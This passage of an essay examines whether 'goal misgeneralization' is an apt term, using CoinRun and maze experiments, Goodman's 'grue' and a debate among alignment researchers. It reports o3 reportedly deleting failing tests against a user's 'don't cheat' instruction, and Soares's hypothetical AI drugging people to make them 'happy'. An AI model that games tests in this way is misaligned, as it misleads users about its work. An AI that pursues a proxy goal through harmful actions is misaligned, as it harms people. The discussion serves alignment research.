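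4. Anyone who calls its behavior an error is relying on something outside the data, namely what the designers wanted.

A commenter on *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, whom another participant calls Joe, objected that "misgeneralization" suggests "too strong an idea of some natural correct generalization". Joe preferred "malgeneralization", which would mean only that the outcome was unwelcome.

The problem is older than machine learning. In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated it with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the second claim implies that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue.

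"Grue" looks contrived because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered with a second word, "bleen", which swaps green and blue in that definition. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would define green as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen", so our word would look contrived to them. He concluded that "green" has the advantage because people have long used it to make predictions, which is a fact about people rather than about emeralds.

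A goal of this kind is easy to construct for the corridor: "go to the coin if it is in cell 7, and otherwise go to cell 1". An agent with this goal would behave perfectly in training and go to the left-hand end in the test. The training data fit this goal as well as they fit the other two, although no experimenter would list it in advance.

Langosco and colleagues attribute what the agent does when the coin is moved to the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm. They think "move right" was probably easier for their CoinRun agent to learn than "move to the coin", so if any goal was the natural one for that agent, it was the proxy, "move right".

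### An agent that never had the concept

In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a different complaint. He describes two AI systems that both seem, during training, to be trying to make people happy. One cares about something like happiness, but its concept matches ours only in ordinary cases. When it becomes powerful enough, it locks everyone in separate cells and pumps them full of opiates. The other never cared about happiness. It behaved kindly because of a balance among other desires, such as for energy and memory, and that balance shifts once the system becomes more capable.

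Soares finds "misgeneralization" misleading in both cases, but worse in the second. He draws a comparison with evolution, which selected primates for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes they pass on. When primates became clever enough to invent condoms, they had hardly any concept of genetic fitness to stretch too far, and the concept they had was not their goal. Langosco and colleagues use the same example for the opposite purpose, treating people who care about food and love instead of their number of descendants as a standard illustration of proxy goals.

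The distinction matters to Soares because he thinks the two failures need different remedies. Designers would have to make the first system's concept match ours even in extreme cases, and get the second system to care about a single concept in the first place. He thinks Ngo and colleagues mix the two under one heading, and he worries that readers will then dismiss both because a smarter system would surely understand what people mean by happiness, even though a system can understand the concept without pursuing it.

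Some commenters did not accept the division. A co-author of the paper by Langosco and colleagues argued that the first system may not be a case of goal misgeneralization. If its training rewarded it for making people happy, and drugged people count as happy, then it is still doing well on its training objective, and the objective is at fault. Another commenter thought the difference between one clean but wrong goal and a jumble of desires was only a matter of degree, since what counts as one goal depends on how the observer divides things up.

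The experiments give Soares some support. The Monster Gridworld agents resemble his second system, because their tastes for shields and apples worked well together only while monsters were around. In CoinRun, the critic's forecasts of reward were no higher when a coin was visible, so there is little sign that the agent had ever linked the coin with reward. Yet Langosco and colleagues write in the caption introducing the experiment that the agent's ability to solve levels generalizes but "its goal of collecting coins does not". Soares objects to this wording because it implies that the agent had such a goal in training and lost it when the coin moved. They found only that "it is trying to get the coin" described the agent's play in training but not in the test.

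### Wrong by whose standard?

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, replied that he and Soares interpret both parts of "misgeneralization" differently. Soares takes generalizing to be something an agent does in its head. Byrnes uses the word neutrally, for whatever an agent does in other situations after being rewarded in some. He takes "mis" to mean wrong from the programmer's point of view, whereas Soares takes it to mean wrong from the agent's.

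Byrnes first wrote that the prefix "mis-" marks behavior that makes the programmer unhappy. After Joe's reply, he revised this to behavior that is wrong relative to what the software was intended to do. A programmer who expects her code to do X and sees it do Y will say it did the wrong thing, because she is comparing it with a specification, even if that specification exists only in her head.

Joe accepted that the word could work this way, like "misbehave" and unlike "misfire", but still thought it hurt clear communication more than it helped. He also had reservations about "malgeneralization", since people might take it as short for "malicious generalization". Byrnes was unconvinced at the time, but in April 2025 he wrote in *steve2152's Shortform* that "goal malgeneralization" did seem like an improvement and that he might start using it.

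Byrnes's reply seems right as an account of what researchers mean. Ngo and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as competently advancing a high-level goal "but not the intended one", which explicitly refers to the designers' intent. The comparison with a software bug is less helpful for finding the cause. A programmer can usually trace a bug to a faulty line, but in CoinRun the reward code was correct, the learning algorithm worked as designed, and the agent did well on the levels it was given. The nearest thing to a faulty line is the decision to put the coin in the same place in all 100,000 levels. Changing the levels or using a learner with different biases could fix the result, but the term "misgeneralization" locates the problem only in the learner.

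The CoinRun agent's critic did make a mistake in the stricter sense. When the coin was elsewhere, it forecast a high reward at the end wall that never came. That forecast was wrong regardless of what anyone wanted the agent to do. In the same 2025 comment, Byrnes ties "misgeneralization" to this kind of error, at least for agents that plan with a learned estimate of value. On this account, such an agent's goal has misgeneralized if the estimate disagrees with the reward a plan eventually earns. The CoinRun policy, however, only chooses moves and makes no forecasts, so it can't make this kind of error.

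### Huskies and snow

The commenter who held that a "behavioral goal" misgeneralizes used CoinRun to defend the term. During training, an observer could have modeled the CoinRun agent as pursuing the coin, the right-hand end or the reward itself. Moving the coin showed that modeling the agent as pursuing the coin doesn't always work.

The commenter compared this to an image classifier that is supposed to recognize huskies but has learned to detect snow. As long as every husky in the pictures stands in snow, "it detects huskies" and "it detects snow" predict the same labels. They predict different labels for a picture of a husky on grass, and the commenter called the result "concept misgeneralization".

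This answers Soares's objection, but not Joe's, because a behavioral goal doesn't require the agent to have had any concept of a coin. A classifier that labels every snowy picture "husky" detects snow perfectly, and it counts as faulty only because someone wanted to find huskies.

The defense also makes it less clear what has gone wrong. Langosco and colleagues write that test reward is low "because the behavioral objective misgeneralizes", but the behavioral objective they settled on was "move right", and the agent moved right as reliably in the test as in training. That objective generalized very well, while the observer's other model, "it is after the coin", failed.

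### The coin still pays

The CoinRun designers' goal is written into their program. After the coin has moved, the program still gives 10 points for touching it and nothing for anything else. Anyone can run the program and see that the agent scores poorly, whatever they think the agent should have done.

The designer's goal is a real standard, but the agent had no access to the part that distinguishes it from other goals that fit the training data. Suppose a teacher writes 2, 4, 8 and asks for the next number. One pupil keeps doubling and answers 16. Another notices that the gaps are 2 and 4, expects the next gap to be 6, and answers 14. If the answer key gives 16, the second pupil gets no marks, even though 14 is also a sensible way to continue the series.

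A defender of the prefix "mis-" could say that an agent misgeneralizes when it pursues something that merely accompanied its reward in training instead of the cause of that reward. The coin caused the reward and the wall did not, since without the coin the agent would have received no reward for reaching the wall. This would have been true whatever the designers had hoped for. Langosco and colleagues come near this idea when they suggest that some existing learning methods might help a model "learn the true cause of the reward".

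The causal standard has two difficulties. First, the coin was always at the end of the level in training, so the agent could not have learned from experience whether the coin or the wall was the cause. Second, the coin is not the last cause in the chain. Touching it makes the program add 10 to the score, so an agent that pursued the score by any available means would track the cause more closely than one that pursued coins. By the causal standard, that agent would generalize best, but designers who wanted coins would disagree if it raised the score without touching one. Preferring the coin to both the wall, which comes before it, and the score, which comes after it, therefore requires appealing to the designers' intention.

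### A maze without an answer key

In one maze experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Unlike the coin in CoinRun, neither test object had ever earned a reward, so this experiment lacks even CoinRun's standard for judging which choice was correct. Read strictly, the training reward of "10 points for the yellow line" applies to neither object, and it extends just as easily to "yellow things" as to "lines".

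Langosco and colleagues recognize that the label depends on what the designer intended. The caption to their pictures of the maze calls the result goal misgeneralization only if the agent "is meant to collect lines and not gems". The rest of the paper is less careful. It lists "navigating to the yellow object" among the proxies that the agents learned in place of the intended objective, and says that the correct reward function was not enough to guarantee "correct goal generalization" here. But nothing in the experiment made lines the correct choice, and the same runs would have been a success if the team had wanted yellow objects.

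Joe's objection is therefore much stronger for this maze than for CoinRun. The formal definition of goal misgeneralization requires the agent to earn a low reward in the test, so the maze experiment doesn't show a failure until someone decides which object the reward is for. The experiment still shows that, given a choice between an object that shares the color of its old target and one that shares the shape, the agent goes for color (or for what it can see).

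### Does the reward function extend to the test?

The definition of Langosco and colleagues starts from a reward function

R : S × A × S → ℝ

which gives a number for each combination of a state, an action and the state that follows, where S contains all valid states. Levels with the coin in the middle are valid states of the game, so R covers them from the outset. The definition assumes that the training reward has something to say about the test, and does not argue for it.

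The paper's co-author called this step "generally sketchy" in the discussion. The doubt seems unimportant for CoinRun, because the same code runs in training and in the test, so nobody has to extend anything. In the gem maze, someone has to choose between two extensions. Where the reward comes from human judgment, there may be no code to run.

Another commenter added that objectives such as "predict the next word of this human-written text" or "get a high rating from this person" apply only where there is a text or a person, so it is unclear what perfect generalization to other situations would be. One could define it as the best performance on all available data, but the definition would then change whenever someone produced more data.

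The same commenter suggested keeping the term but defining it relative to an ideal. With unlimited data and training time, a model should converge on an ideal implementation of its objective, and misgeneralization would be any failure to reach that ideal. But if the coin is at the end of every level, a model can succeed by pursuing either the coin or the end, however many levels it trains on. Training would favor the coin only if some levels had the coin elsewhere, and the designers decide whether to include such levels.

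Language models usually have no reward function once they are deployed. Byrnes made this point about o3, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. People called this "reward hacking", but a deployed model receives no reward to hack. Byrnes imagines a customer who writes "Please debug this code. Don't cheat," after which o3 deletes the tests that the code was failing. This is plainly wrong because it goes against the customer's request. Byrnes allows that the habit may have come from training, whether or not that training rewarded cheating.

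For such a model, test reward is undefined until an experimenter chooses how to score its answers. Sometimes the choice is obvious. In the experiment where the correct option was always A, the answer to an arithmetic problem stayed the same wherever it appeared on the list, so the experimenters could score the shuffled questions without considering anyone's preferences. When someone asks a model for advice, there may be no agreed way to score the response. InstructGPT's human raters, for example, apparently disagreed about harmful questions.

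### Swapping the labels

Reversing the designer's preference is one way to find out how much it contributes to a result. If the CoinRun designers had wanted the agent to reach the end of the level, had written their reward code accordingly, and had put the coin there as decoration, training would have gone the same way, as it did with the two teams in the corridor.

Armstrong and colleagues give a definition that makes the effect easy to see. Let π be the agent's policy, E the training levels, E′ the test levels and R the true reward, and let π^R be a policy that earns as much of R as possible. The agent's goal has misgeneralized if there is some other reward R′ such that

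π ≈ π^R′ ≈ π^R in E

π ≈ π^R′ ≉ π^R in E′

The definition requires the agent to act in training like something that maximizes the true reward R and also like something that maximizes another reward R′, and to act in the test only like something that maximizes R′. If R rewards reaching the coin and R′ rewards reaching the end of the level, the CoinRun agent meets both conditions, at least roughly. If R instead rewards reaching the end, the agent acts in the test like a policy that maximizes R, so no choice of R′ satisfies the definition. The policy and the levels are the same in both cases, and only the choice of true reward differs.

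The following table applies the swap to several findings from CoinRun.

| Finding | Verdict if the coin was intended | Verdict if the end was intended |
|---|---|---|
| The agent passes a moved coin and reaches the end | failure | success |
| The agent dies or gets stuck before reaching either | failure | failure |
| The agent walks on through a permeable end wall | none | failure, if it was supposed to stop there |
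| Rewarding moved coins in 2% of training levels makes agents miss fewer coins | improvement | damage |

The swap reverses the verdict on the agent's goal, but the findings in the left-hand column still hold. The agent heads right, deals competently with enemies and obstacles on the way, and usually leaves the coin behind. The attribution of a goal rests on these findings, so it doesn't depend on anyone's view of what the agent should have done. The judgment that an agent is incompetent also still holds, at least where Langosco and colleagues apply it, because they count a capability failure only when the agent reaches neither the coin nor the end.

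The third row shows that the agent can still fail after the swap. A team that wanted the agent to stop at the end of the level would have been content with the results for the moved coins but alarmed by those for the permeable wall. That team would probably never have thought of moving the coin. Designers' goals affect which tests they think of running, and so which of an agent's habits they discover, but not what the agent does in any given test.

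Two definitions of goal misgeneralization usually agree, but they can disagree when the training reward doesn't match what the designers want. Suppose the designers want the agent to reach the end of the level, but their code rewards it only for getting the coin. When the coin is moved, the agent goes to the end, as the designers hoped, and scores badly. This is goal misgeneralization under the definition of Langosco and colleagues, because the agent is goal-directed and its reward is low. It isn't under that of Ngo and colleagues, because the agent is advancing the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues call the training reward "the intended objective", which is accurate only when the code rewards what the designers want.

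### Keeping the goals open

Experimenters can avoid presuming that the designer's goal is the natural one by dropping the prefix "mis-". "Goal generalization" covers whatever goal an agent turns out to pursue in new situations, and experimenters can say separately whether anyone wanted that goal. Langosco and colleagues already use the phrase, though often with "correct" in front of it. The forced-choice experiment with 298 maze agents shows that experimenters lose little by this change. It reports how strongly each agent was drawn to each color and shape, which doesn't require an intended color or shape.

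The neutral term has a drawback, because people mostly study these agents to learn when a system will do something its designers didn't want. A paper can address this by stating the intended goal before the test and reporting how well the agent did on each candidate goal. A reader who has a different goal in mind can then use the same results to reach a different verdict.

Armstrong and colleagues built a similar openness about the goal into the agent itself. Because more than one reward function may fit the original training, their method, ACE ("algorithm for concept extrapolation"), searches for the alternatives before settling on a goal. They applied it to CoinRun.

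1. The agent trained on levels with the coin at the end, which showed it which situations earned a reward and which did not.
2. It explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, moving mainly to the right, and stored the images from the first 50 steps. It received no rewards there.
3. ACE compared the new images with the earlier examples and produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
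4. One of two rules turned the candidates into a single goal. The "prudent" version simply maximized the average of the two. In the other version, a person would look at two pictures, each typical of a high score on one candidate, and pick the one that showed what was wanted.
5. With the coin candidate chosen, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new kind of level, using its own estimate of the reward.

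The prudent agent got the coin in 65.42% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the ordinary agent and 71.70% for the agent with the human choice. Averaging therefore achieved about 61% of the human choice's gain over the crude baseline program, without anyone saying which goal was right.

An agent that maximizes the average should try to reach both the coin and the end, and the best order depends on whether reaching the coin ends the level. Suppose the corridor agent starts in cell 4 with the coin in cell 2, gets half a point on first reaching the coin and half a point on first reaching the end, and discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. If it takes the coin first and then goes to the end, it earns 0.5 × (0.9² + 0.9⁷), or about 0.64. But if taking the coin ends the level, as it did for Langosco and colleagues, it earns only 0.5 × 0.9², or about 0.41. It would then earn more by going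 to the end first and coming back for the coin, which gives 0.5 × (0.9³ + 0.9⁸), or about 0.58. In CoinRun, coming back means facing the obstacles a second time, which may be one reason the prudent agent got fewer coins than the agent told to ignore the end.

Averaging also works only when an agent can satisfy both candidate goals. If a run in the gem maze ends at the first object the agent reaches, the yellow object and the line are each worth half a point on average, and the agent has no reason to prefer one except distance.

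The results are encouraging, but the comparison is not quite fair because the ACE agent had practiced on the new levels before the test, while the ordinary agent had never seen them. The practice was short compared with the original 200 million steps, but it could still have helped the agent survive as well as find coins. An agent that got the same practice with the other candidate goal, reaching the end, would have been a useful control. ACE is proprietary, and Armstrong and colleagues say little about how it finds candidate goals.

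That gap matters for the objection because the training data fit endlessly many reward functions, including "go to the coin if it is at the end, and otherwise go to the start". ACE produced two, which happened to be the two that a person would think of. Whatever led it to those two narrowed the options, as the designer's preference does elsewhere. The person then chose explicitly between them by picking a picture, which supplied the one bit of information that the training data lacked.

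Armstrong and colleagues expect that the agent will eventually be able to make this choice itself. It could not choose among the candidates from the levels alone. It would need to know something about the people who built the game, such as that they usually put a coin in a level for players to collect. It would then be using their preferences too, but inferring them instead of asking.
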